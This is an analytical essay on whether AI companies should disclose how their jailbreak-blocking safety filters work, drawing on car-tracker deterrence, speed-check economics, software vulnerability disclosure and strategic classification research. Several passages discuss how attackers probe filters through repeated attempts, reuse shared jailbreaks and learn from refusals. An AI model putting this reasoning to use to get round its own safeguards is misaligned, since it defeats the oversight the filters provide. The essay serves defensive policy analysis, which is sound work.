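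The researchers counted victims in each country, not attackers. They argue that attackers and victims are usually in the same country because players tend to attack other players nearby. The start of the campaign also coincided with the sentencing of a British teenager for his part in a large booter. Attacks on the UK dipped for about three weeks around then, which is too short to explain a trend that stayed flat for months. The evidence still comes from one campaign in one country, compared mainly with the United States.

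News of punishment had weaker effects. Collier and colleagues found no consistent benefit from highly publicised court cases, and the drops that followed some of them were mostly short. One plausible reason is that search adverts reach people who are about to buy and may not know that buying is a crime, rather than news readers in general.

Takedowns worked better, but they combine publicity with the removal of the service. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domain names and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. The news may have frightened some customers, and others may have failed to find a working site. Publicity can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the takedown of a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in several countries but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals.

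### Trackers that thieves can't see

The best-known argument for hiding a protective measure concerns Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997) reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.

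Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, contrasted Lojack with a visible lock. A thief who sees a lock can go to the next car, so the lock's owner may gain at a neighbour's expense. Cars with Lojack carry no sticker, so a thief can't tell which to avoid. Lojack therefore doesn't make its owner's car less likely to be stolen than the one parked beside it, and any fall in theft benefits every car owner in the city.

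They estimated that in central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year. The owner got less than 10% of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more tracker was up to 15 times its cost. *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, reports that the data covered 57 cities from 1981 to 1994, and that only 2% of cars had a tracker five years after the system reached a city.

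In a hypothetical city where 2% of 100,000 cars have trackers, the estimate implies that the 2,000 devices would prevent about 670 thefts a year. If thieves would otherwise have stolen 3,000 cars, only about 60 of those would have had a tracker. Recovering 60 cars can't by itself prevent 670 thefts, so thieves must have become more cautious, or police must have followed the few trackers to much larger theft operations and stopped them.

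Some evidence supports the second mechanism. Many stolen cars go to chop shops, which take them apart and sell the pieces. According to the slides, if 3% of cars have trackers, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78% chance of receiving at least one, which could lead police to the whole business. In Los Angeles, trackers led to the breakup of 53 chop shops. Arrests were also three times as common for thefts of cars with the device. Ayres (2007), in *Freakonomics of car theft*, emphasises the fear that Lojack creates among professional thieves, but the estimate combines the effects of fear and arrests.

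The cities weren't a random sample either. Those that got Lojack had more car theft to begin with, and crime was changing quickly in those years. But other crimes didn't change much when the trackers arrived, so a general fall in crime is a poor explanation for the drop in car theft. It also suggests that car thieves didn't turn to other offences in large numbers.

In Mexico, thieves knew much more about which cars had Lojack. Ford fitted it in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurance records to estimate that thefts of those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the prevented thefts moved to those states. He found no clear increase in thefts of other models, probably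 because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

| What thieves could know or experience | United States | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| That trackers exist | Public | Public |
| Which cars have one | Secret | Public, by model and state |
| Where in the car it is | Secret | Secret |
| Thefts of cars without one | Fell | Rose in other states, for the same models |

Even in Mexico, where telling thieves which cars to avoid hurt some other owners, total theft fell by roughly 97 cars a year. The size of the displacement is less certain than its direction, since an earlier version of the research, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that thefts elsewhere had replaced most of those prevented. In the later version, Gonzalez-Navarro also had no untouched control group and relied on each area's trend before the trackers arrived.

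The American system was publicly known, but the placement of its trackers was kept private. A tracker that nobody had heard of would still help police recover a car, but it couldn't deter thieves until word of arrests spread. Disclosing an AI filter's scope can be closer to the Mexican arrangement, because readers can infer from a list of blocked topics which topics are open. Publishing the filter's thresholds would be more like telling thieves where to find the transmitter.

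### When to announce the location of checks

Economists have used speed checks to work out when an authority should reveal where it is looking. Suppose a district has ten roads with 100 drivers on each. Police can cover two roads a day and fine every speeder there €100. Drivers know that two roads have checks. If they don't know which two, anyone who speeds has a one-in-five chance of a fine, so speeding costs €20 on average. If police name the roads, speeding costs €100 on those two and nothing on the other eight.

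| Value of speeding to each driver | Speeders if locations are secret | Speeders if locations are public | Speeders if locations are public and drivers can change roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| €30 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

When speeding is worth €10 to a driver, secret checks deter everybody, and announcing their locations would lead 800 drivers to speed. When it is worth €30, secret checks deter nobody because speeding costs a driver only €20 on average in fines. Police then do better to announce the locations, which at least prevents speeding on two roads. That advantage disappears if drivers can switch roads without inconvenience. If police hid the existence of the checks as well as their locations, all 1,000 drivers would speed in both cases, at least until enough of them had been fined.

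Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies the same reasoning to exams. A school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what a test will cover, because the possibility of being tested on anything wouldn't be enough to make them study.

Real drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), a driver speeds if that gain exceeds the probability of a check multiplied by the penalty. If each extra check deters fewer drivers than the one before, police should spread their checks evenly. If a little enforcement deters almost nobody and a lot deters many, they should concentrate it on one group and tell that group about it. They never need more than two levels of enforcement.

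In the paper's simplest example, 50 people out of 100 would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would do so unless they were certain that police would catch them. Police can check 50 people. Random checks deter nobody, so there are 50 crimes. If police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, there are 25. The example depends on people being unable to change their eye colour, and Eeckhout and colleagues say that the policy works only if offenders can't easily switch from the people being checked to those who aren't.

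They applied the model to radar checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announced the place and approximate time of some checks. They estimated that slightly more enforcement would save lives worth about as much as the extra enforcement cost. This estimate can help police decide how many checks to run, but it doesn't compare the programme with an identical one that police didn't announce.

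Bauernschuster and Rekers (2019), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, found that one-day mass speed checks announced in media campaigns reduced traffic accidents. The campaigns also warned about the dangers of speeding. Drivers may have responded to the safety message, the announcement or the police themselves, so the result is evidence that the checks and campaigns together reduced accidents, but not that announcing the checks made them more effective.

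### What offenders have to believe

For publicity to deter people, they have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the measure is real and might affect them. Bowers and Johnson describe earlier research in which officials put up speed-camera signs where there were no cameras, and about half the drivers surveyed said they had slowed down. Smith and colleagues suggest that police could test how far they can exaggerate, for instance by advertising more decoy cars than they use. They admit that this means lying or exaggerating, but argue that it may be justified. Clarke and Eck add that police must understand how offenders see the situation and know how to deceive them about it.

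To be deterred, offenders must also expect to lose something. In Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 version, a thief steals a car if B(1 − P) − JP is at least C. B is the payment for the car, P is the probability that the police or a tracker stops him, J is the cost of going to jail and C is the cost of attempting the theft. Publicity works by raising the thief's estimate of P.

In an example with invented numbers, the car is worth 1,000 to the thief (B), jail is a loss of 5,000 (J) and the cost of trying is 100 (C). If he thinks his chance of being caught (P) is 10%, his expected gain before subtracting C is 400, so he steals the car. If he thinks it is 20%, he expects to lose 200 even before subtracting C, so he doesn't. A modest change in belief is enough to deter him because jail is so much worse than coming home without a car.

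Somebody trying to jailbreak an AI model often pays nothing for the attempt and has little reason to expect punishment. If J and C are both zero, trying is worthwhile whenever P is below 100%. A company could truthfully convince this person that its filter stops 99% of attempts and still not deter them.

Repetition raises a car thief's risk but improves a jailbreaker's chances. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a chop shop that handles 50 cars has a 78% chance of receiving at least one. By the same arithmetic, somebody with a 3% chance of beating a filter on each try, independent of the others, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Bluffing about a filter is also difficult because attempts take little effort. Probing can reveal that the filter is weaker than its maker claims, whereas a thief can't safely steal a few cars to find out how many have trackers.

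Companies can penalise attempts at misuse. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block, and OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that look risky. Publicising those penalties is more likely to deter people than publicising the filter's accuracy, particularly people who would lose an account they value. The British adverts are the closest precedent, because they warned people about the legal consequences and revealed nothing about how police detect an attack. However, a ban is a much weaker threat than prosecution, and it matters little to someone who can open another account or use another company's model.

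If an AI company overstated how much biology its filter blocks, honest biologists would believe it too, and some would stop asking questions that the model would have answered. Exaggeration doesn't have this further drawback for police, because news of a burglary patrol is unlikely to put off anyone except burglars.

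## What does computer security teach about keeping defences secret?

Unlike burglars, hackers can often test a defence hundreds of times before they commit a crime. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether a secret defence can survive that much testing. The rule they cite most often comes from the design of ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher system shouldn't rely on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key, and its designer should treat everything else, including the method, as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

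A cipher has a method, which is the general procedure for scrambling a message, and a key, which is the secret value that particular correspondents use with it. A toy cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places has at most 26 keys, so anyone who knows the method can try them all. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so knowing the method hardly helps. In a good cipher, even an almost correct key produces gibberish, so an attacker can't tell from a failed guess what to try next.

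Keys are also easy to replace. If a spy steals a key, the correspondents can choose another, but a stolen method may be built into millions of devices. Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to change them easily.

It's hard to say which part of an AI filter would count as the key. The blocking threshold is secret and easy to change, but it is a single number that users can estimate by probing. The classifier's weights are far harder to guess, and a company can replace them by retraining. But a new classifier trained on the same rules and examples would probably block similar requests, so many old jailbreaks might still work, whereas an old cipher key is useless once the correspondents have changed it. A vetted user's login is closer to a real key, since the company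 issues it and can revoke it, but it controls who gets looser limits and doesn't help the filter recognise harmful requests.

A jailbreak also works somewhat like a key, except that nobody chose it and the company doesn't know how many others exist. So a filter can't pass Kerckhoffs's test as a cipher can. Secrecy may provide some of the filter's protection, which could partly explain why OpenAI's in-house testers, who knew more about the safeguards, had more success against Astra than outside firms did.

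The principle is still useful for designing filters. Designers who follow it assume that attackers know the system, but they don't have to publish anything. A company could build a filter to withstand full disclosure and then keep the details private as an extra precaution.

### When secrecy works

Programmers often say "there is no security through obscurity", while a slogan in the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001), a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each is right. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it, and so will any friends he can warn.

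Swire developed this draft into an article in 2004. The article sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

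In Swire's model, secrecy is best in the military case and disclosure is best in the open-source case. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it rates each factor as high or low without using numbers. The model can't settle a close case, but it identifies what someone would need to know about an AI filter.

Swire's most important factor is how often attackers can try again. He reported that US military computers faced more than 10,000 attacks a month, far too many for a hidden trap to keep working. Attempts on an AI filter are also easy to repeat, so the details that determine what it blocks are unlikely to stay secret for long. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that a hacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that this isn't true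 of software on somebody else's system. An AI company runs its filter on its own system, so it can limit attempts, charge for them or ban accounts. If finding a weakness takes 500 attempts and the company bans an account after 50, an attacker needs ten accounts.

Defences also differ in how much attackers learn from each attempt. An intruder who falls into a pit discovers it, but a hidden camera can record many intruders without any of them noticing. Similarly, a user whose request is refused immediately knows which request triggered the filter, while someone who loses an account a week later, after a review of stored conversations, may not know which message was responsible. The details of monitoring are therefore likely to stay secret longer than the topics a filter blocks.

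Jailbreaks are easy to share because most of them are plain text. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how people reuse attacks on language models in Tensor Trust, an online game. Players wrote instructions for a model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. They could read the full text of every attack on their own account. The study covered 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them.

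The players also learned to defend themselves. Among those who returned within a week of being successfully attacked, 78% changed their defence. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The records therefore helped both attackers and defenders, which is Swire's information-sharing case. Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking others, so the records did little to bring in new attackers. The game rewarded attacks and used models that are now old, so the 10% figure may be a poor guide to what people would do with a jailbreak for a commercial product.

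Unlike Tensor Trust players, who could repair their own defences, ordinary users can't repair a company's filter. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use a system, when information can't be sent only to the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a fix. A filter that runs on a company's own computers meets only the first condition, because the company can tell its engineers about a weakness without telling the public, and can make them fix it. In how much disclosure helps defenders, such a filter is therefore closer to a military base than to open-source software. Outside experts may spot weaknesses that the engineers missed, but they can report them privately.

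Together, the factors suggest that secrecy mainly gives an AI company time. That time helps if the company uses it to find and repair weaknesses, but secrecy also reduces the pressure to do so. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a summary of his later work, distinguishes secrecy that improves security from secrecy that helps a company beat its competitors. A company could keep a classifier's training data secret for both reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

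### What happened after people published software flaws

Software researchers have better evidence on flaw disclosure than AI researchers do. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) searched traffic from 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no legitimate users) for attacks on 328 randomly chosen software flaws. The traffic came from nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were secret, some were public without a patch (a fix that users install), and some were public with a patch.

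The researchers used the secret flaws as a control group. They estimated that publishing a flaw led to 0.74 more attacks per machine per day, and that patching an already public flaw led to 0.48 fewer. Both figures appear to contain a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the calculation counts this as a rise. Correcting the error cuts the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day, which could easily be chance, and eliminates the estimated benefit of patching. A separate regression, which compares each flaw with itself over time, still links publication to about 0.11 more attacks a day. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks, so none of these estimates is very reliable.

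The study also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was announced without a patch, but only 16 days after one was announced with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learned what was wrong from the patch. But vendors may have been quicker to patch the flaws that were easiest to attack, which would shorten the time to the first attack even if nobody studied the patches.

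A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared attacks on flaws that finders had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws they had first reported privately (limited disclosure). The data, which Mitra and Ransbotham describe in LSE Business Review, came from 2.4 billion intrusion detection alerts at 960 firms. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same as after limited disclosure. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff.

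Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because full disclosure also made firms protect themselves sooner. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. The same number of attacks may still do different amounts of harm, because early attacks are more likely to hit unpatched systems. People who find flaws also choose how to disclose them, so some of the difference may come from the flaws rather than the method of disclosure.

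Publishing flaws could still be worth the extra early attacks if it made vendors repair them faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied this in 2005 using records from SecurityFocus, a vulnerability database, and CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and warns the public. They reported that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed that team's data for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer. The blogger's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model. But the first model's printed results seem to show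 the opposite. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the average behind the 35% figure is positive for private disclosure. The original study is therefore better evidence than the reanalysis that publicity speeds up repairs.

Publishing exploit code, a working program that uses the flaw, may have a different effect. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that releasing the code before a patch gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies fix the flaws faster, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead* offers another interpretation. Security firms use published exploits to write detection rules, so an apparent 47-day shift in the timing of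 attacks may only mean that defenders noticed them earlier. The same problem could affect any study that counts attacks by matching them to known patterns, including the ones that used honeypots and intrusion alerts.

### Coordinated disclosure

This evidence did not settle the argument. In eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "the worst we can do, except for everything else". He thought nothing would improve if people kept flaws secret. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws did any measurable good, and concluded that software improved too little to justify disclosing them.

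Coordinated disclosure emerged from this dispute as a compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a patch, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. A deadline for publication keeps the vendor from delaying indefinitely. In 2004, Arora, Telang and Xu supported the compromise with a theoretical model in which neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. In their model, a policymaker can push vendors to work faster by shortening the private period.

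SecurityWeek describes a 2018 case involving Drupal, a system for running websites. A researcher warned the developers about a dangerous flaw, and details of how to exploit it came out only after they had issued a patch. Attackers made thousands of attempts in April and May but soon lost interest, mainly because so many site owners had installed the patch. This coordination gave owners a defence before the attacks began, although it didn't prevent the attacks.

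AI companies have adopted parts of this arrangement, including private channels for reporting jailbreaks. Whether the rest would work for them depends on how closely jailbreaks resemble software flaws.

### How a filter differs from software

People debating whether to publish AI research have often drawn their conclusions from software security. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that this is a mistake, because disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, and the same may not be true in other fields. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists.

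Programmers can usually fix a software flaw without affecting ordinary users. If a program crashes because it never checks the length of a password, a programmer can add the check, and nobody with a normal password will notice the difference. An AI safety filter draws a statistical boundary, so it has no faulty line of code to correct. Moving the boundary to catch a jailbreak tends to catch harmless requests too, as Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report did. These false positives can add up over many repairs in a way that the side effects of software patches generally don't. If each of 20 repairs raised the false-positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the filter would block an extra 2% of harmless requests. Better training can reverse some of this, as it did for Anthropic's biology classifier, but it takes more work than writing a patch.

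*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no simple, robust way to patch a language model itself. According to the paper, light retraining to make a model safer doesn't hold up well against attackers, and a more reliable repair would probably mean training the model again at great expense. The paper is about models whose developers publish everything, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to a company's private filter. But if a jailbreak exploits the model's own behavior as well as a gap in the classifier, the company has the same difficulty repairing the model.

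No one expects a filter to be free of jailbreaks either. Large programs always have undiscovered flaws too, which is partly why Rescorla doubted the value of finding them. Removing ten jailbreaks would greatly improve a filter that had 20, but an attacker would hardly notice the change in one that had 100,000. The time it takes to find a working jailbreak matters more than the number that exist, so repairs can still help if they remove the easiest jailbreaks and leave attackers with more work.

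The company has a large advantage over an ordinary software vendor because it runs the filter on its own computers and can update it for every user at once, whereas a vendor has to wait for customers to install a patch. Arora and colleagues' model of attacks offers a way to compare the two. If attackers make k random attempts, a share n of systems has the flaw, and owners have patched a share θ of those, the expected number of successes is kn(1 − θ). This assumes that an installed patch always works. A filter repair may stop only a share r of attempts where it is installed, so the expected number becomes kn(1 − rθ).

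The invented figures below assume 1,000 attempts on systems that all had the flaw at first (n = 1).

| Situation | Repair stops (r) | Repair installed (θ) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with 60% of systems patched | 100% | 60% | 400 |
| Company's filter, just after the repair | 99% | 100% | 10 |
| Company's filter, after attackers adapt | 70% | 100% | 300 |
| Downloaded model, whose malicious users leave out the repair | 99% | 0% | 1,000 |

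A software vendor's main problem is raising θ, while an AI company's is keeping r from falling. Zingg and colleagues worry about the case in the last row of the table, and point out that a developer can't force people to run an output filter on a model they have downloaded.

One of the best arguments for publishing software flaws is that owners need to hear about a flaw so that they can install the patch. This argument is weaker for hosted AI models, because their users get the repair without doing anything. Attackers can't download the repair and study it, although they can notice that a jailbreak has stopped working. Publishing a flaw can still put pressure on a slow company and help other developers whose models have similar weaknesses.

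Publishing a jailbreak after the repair is also less dangerous than publishing a software exploit while many systems remain unpatched. The main risk to the repaired system is that attackers will adapt the published text to get through. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether describing the technique, without publishing the full text, would let defenders repair the weakness while giving attackers less to copy.

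## When does knowing a filter's rule help people get around it?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model of people who learn a classifier's rule and change their behaviour to suit it. It introduces the model with a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody will read, and the number stops predicting success.

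### A published rule and people who respond to it

The model is a game with two players. The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects each person based on their features x. The person then decides whether to change x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 to them and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains them 2, and they do it only if it costs less than that. The designer knows the cost function c when choosing f, and wants f to give the right answer about the person as they were before the change.

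Suppose a bank's applicants have credit scores, and that those above 600 would repay a loan while the rest would default. Applicants can raise their scores, perhaps by opening extra credit cards, but the cost is high enough that nobody will raise theirs by 50 points or more. If the bank publishes a threshold of 600, everyone above 550 gets a loan, including the defaulters between 550 and 600. A bank that expects this publishes a threshold of 650 instead. Applicants between 600 and 650 then raise their scores and get loans, while those at 600 or below find it too expensive. The bank makes no mistakes even though everyone knows its rule, but some creditworthy people have to spend effort to qualify.

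This solution fails when applicants can easily change their scores. If a point cost 0.004, applicants could raise their scores by almost 500 points, and the bank would need a threshold of 1,100 on a scale that may stop at 850. An AI filter is closer to this second bank, because rewording a request to an AI model takes very little effort.

Attackers do lose something if the rewording makes the answer less useful. Hardt and colleagues discuss a spammer who could get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but would then have a much less valuable message. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming, and it beat a standard classifier even when gaming was slight. An AI filter can use the same principle by judging what an answer would enable someone to do, since an attacker can easily change his wording but still needs the dangerous part of the answer.

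### When hiding the rule backfires

Banks usually keep their scoring rules secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a designer chooses a rule that anticipates people gaming it but doesn't publish the rule. People then have to guess the rule from the decisions they have seen.

In the bank example, suppose applicants guess that the threshold is 640 when it is really 650. Those between 600 and 640 raise their scores to 640 and stop, and those between 640 and 650 think they are safe and do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, so it loses every good customer between 600 and 650 because of a 10-point mistake. If applicants guess 660 instead, the bank loses only those between 600 and 610, who give up because they think the threshold is out of reach. The others overshoot and get their loans.

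Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in the designer's error rate when the rule is secret. They proved that secrecy can only turn a pass into a fail. That corrects a mistake if the person is unqualified and creates one if they are qualified. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes. If the public rule is wrong about 3% of people and secrecy changes the result for 10%, at most 3% are corrections and at least 7% are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

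They also simulated borrowers gaming the rule, using data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had seen only a few past decisions, and still raised it by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

The result depends on the designer having chosen the rule as if everybody knew it. A designer who could predict people's guesses could choose a rule to suit those guesses and avoid much of the loss. The result also depends on the public rule being accurate. Secrecy can reduce errors, as it consistently did in a simulated population that Ghalme and colleagues constructed.

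These assumptions fit AI filters poorly. If attackers can easily reword their requests, a fully public filter would let many of them through, so secrecy could prevent many errors. The model also counts every error equally. A bank might accept one bad loan to gain one good customer, but a company that filters requests about biological weapons wouldn't allow one dangerous request in order to allow one harmless one. The result applies better to harmless users. A biologist who doesn't know what a filter blocks may reword the wrong part of her question, or give up on one that would have passed with a small change.

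A designer can also disclose part of a rule by publishing a short list of possible rules and privately choosing one. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studied this approach. For example, an employer might announce that an interview will test either problem solving or knowledge of algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both. On artificial data, the best public rule classified 88.4% of people correctly, compared with 94.5% for a list of two possible rules and 99.2% for a list of three. Hiding only the threshold within an announced range helped much less, because it had the same effect as making it harder for people to change in response to the rule.

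These gains come from assuming that people act only if they would succeed under every rule on the list. That is plausible for a candidate who faces months of preparation, but someone who loses nothing when a jailbreak fails has no reason to be so cautious.

### Signals that are cheap to fake

The best evidence from real people comes from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers used an app that recorded how participants used their phones, and offered rewards to those whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard classifiers by an average of 23%, and that of classifiers designed to anticipate gaming by about 8%.

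Disclosure helped people game the rules, but classifiers that gave less weight to easily changed behaviour removed about two-thirds of the damage. For instance, participants could change their outgoing calls more easily than their incoming ones, since an incoming call requires somebody else to ring.

Legal scholars have made a similar argument. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as a change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate of a quality without altering the quality itself. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that harmful gaming is possible only under fairly narrow conditions, in reply to officials and companies who cite gaming as a general reason for secrecy. The algorithm must rely on evidence loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, and people must be able and willing to change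 that evidence. They must also know enough about how the algorithm combines the evidence to change the right things together.

An employee's promise to work hard if promoted is weak evidence, because a lazy employee can make the same promise. Economists call such a signal cheap talk. A user's statement that she is a security researcher is also cheap talk, and a filter that relied on it would stop working once people learned the rule. A company that verifies her employer before loosening her limits has better evidence, and it can disclose the check without making it much easier to fake.

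Cofone and Strandburg also distinguish what an algorithm predicts from how it predicts it. A prisoner who learns that a parole algorithm predicts rearrest can't do much with that fact, but he might benefit from knowing how much weight it gives to good behaviour. They suggest that decision-makers can often disclose which facts an algorithm uses while keeping the weights secret. By the same reasoning, scope disclosure should be less useful than design disclosure to somebody trying to bypass an AI filter, because it describes what the filter is for and not how to pass it.

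Getting around a filter can also be harmless or even useful. If a filter wrongly blocks a biologist's question and she rewords it until she gets an answer, she has corrected the filter's error. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about people who get around a biased hiring algorithm.

Two parts of their argument are weaker for AI filters, though. They expect complexity to protect many algorithms because people can't work out which combination of changes would succeed, but a jailbreaker who can keep trying doesn't need to know that in advance. They also think that, outside law enforcement, people will seldom avoid an algorithm altogether. A job applicant, for example, has to face the employer's algorithm to get that job. But a blocked AI user may be able to get the same help from another model.

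### How secrecy wears out

Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", partly because outsiders can often learn a classifier's rule from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues describe a project in Germany that collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system.

Each decision eliminates some of the rules that the designer might have been using. Suppose a bank's secret threshold score is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and an applicant can apply as often as she likes with any score she chooses. Each answer could eliminate half the remaining possibilities, so ten answers would reveal the threshold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An AI filter has no single number that a user can adjust, and working out everything it blocks would take vastly more attempts. But an attacker needs only one request that works, and he can use what other people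 have already found.

Attackers can learn a secret filter's rule by probing it, but this takes extra attempts. If an attacker needs 200 attempts to get past a secret filter and 50 to get past a published one, publication saves him 150. That matters little if attempts are free and automated, so secrecy helps most when a company already makes probing expensive.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt also depends on the reply. *STACK* (2025) reports that a layered filter is weaker when its refusals show which layer blocked the request. The same detail also helps honest users, which is partly why Anthropic's decision to give no notice at all caused a dispute in June 2026.

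A company can try to change its filter faster than attackers learn how it works. Bambauer and Zarsky list rapid changes among the ways designers respond to gaming, along with greater secrecy, more data, more complex models and factors that are harder for people to alter. But in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, designers who kept a rule secret and periodically retrained it sometimes did badly, and the rule could take a long time to settle or never settle.

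Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, give a theoretical reason to worry that hiding a rule can increase the designer's mistakes. In their model, people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Each earlier rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing.

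Part of the explanation is that the designer also learns less when the rule is hidden. People who can see that they have no chance of passing don't change their features, so the designer sees the true ones. People who are guessing may change their features anyway, and the designer can't tell what the originals were. These are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule would classify everybody correctly, which is doubtful for an AI filter. They also give all mistakes equal weight, but the company benefits when an attacker relies on last month's rule and fails, whereas a harmless user who does the same is wrongly flagged.

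### Total harm from each attempt

The designers in these models count only their own mistakes, so a blocked attacker who succeeds elsewhere counts as a success for the filter. A simple formula can include him. It also puts numbers on the kind of comparison that Swire's model of disclosure left at high and low:

H = (1 − d) × [p + (1 − p) × s × g]

H is the expected harm per intended attempt, where one successful misuse of the protected model counts as 1. A share d of the people who intend an attempt are deterred and give up altogether. Of those who go ahead, a share p bypass the filter. The filter blocks the rest, and a share s of the blocked users switch to a substitute, where they do g times as much harm as they would have with the protected model.

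As an invented example, suppose that with a secret filter 10% of people give up, 5% of the others get through, half of the blocked users switch to a substitute, and the substitute is 30% as harmful as the protected model. Then H = 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.173. Suppose also that disclosure doubles the chance of a bypass to 10%. The table also includes a much stronger substitute that is 90% as harmful as the protected model.

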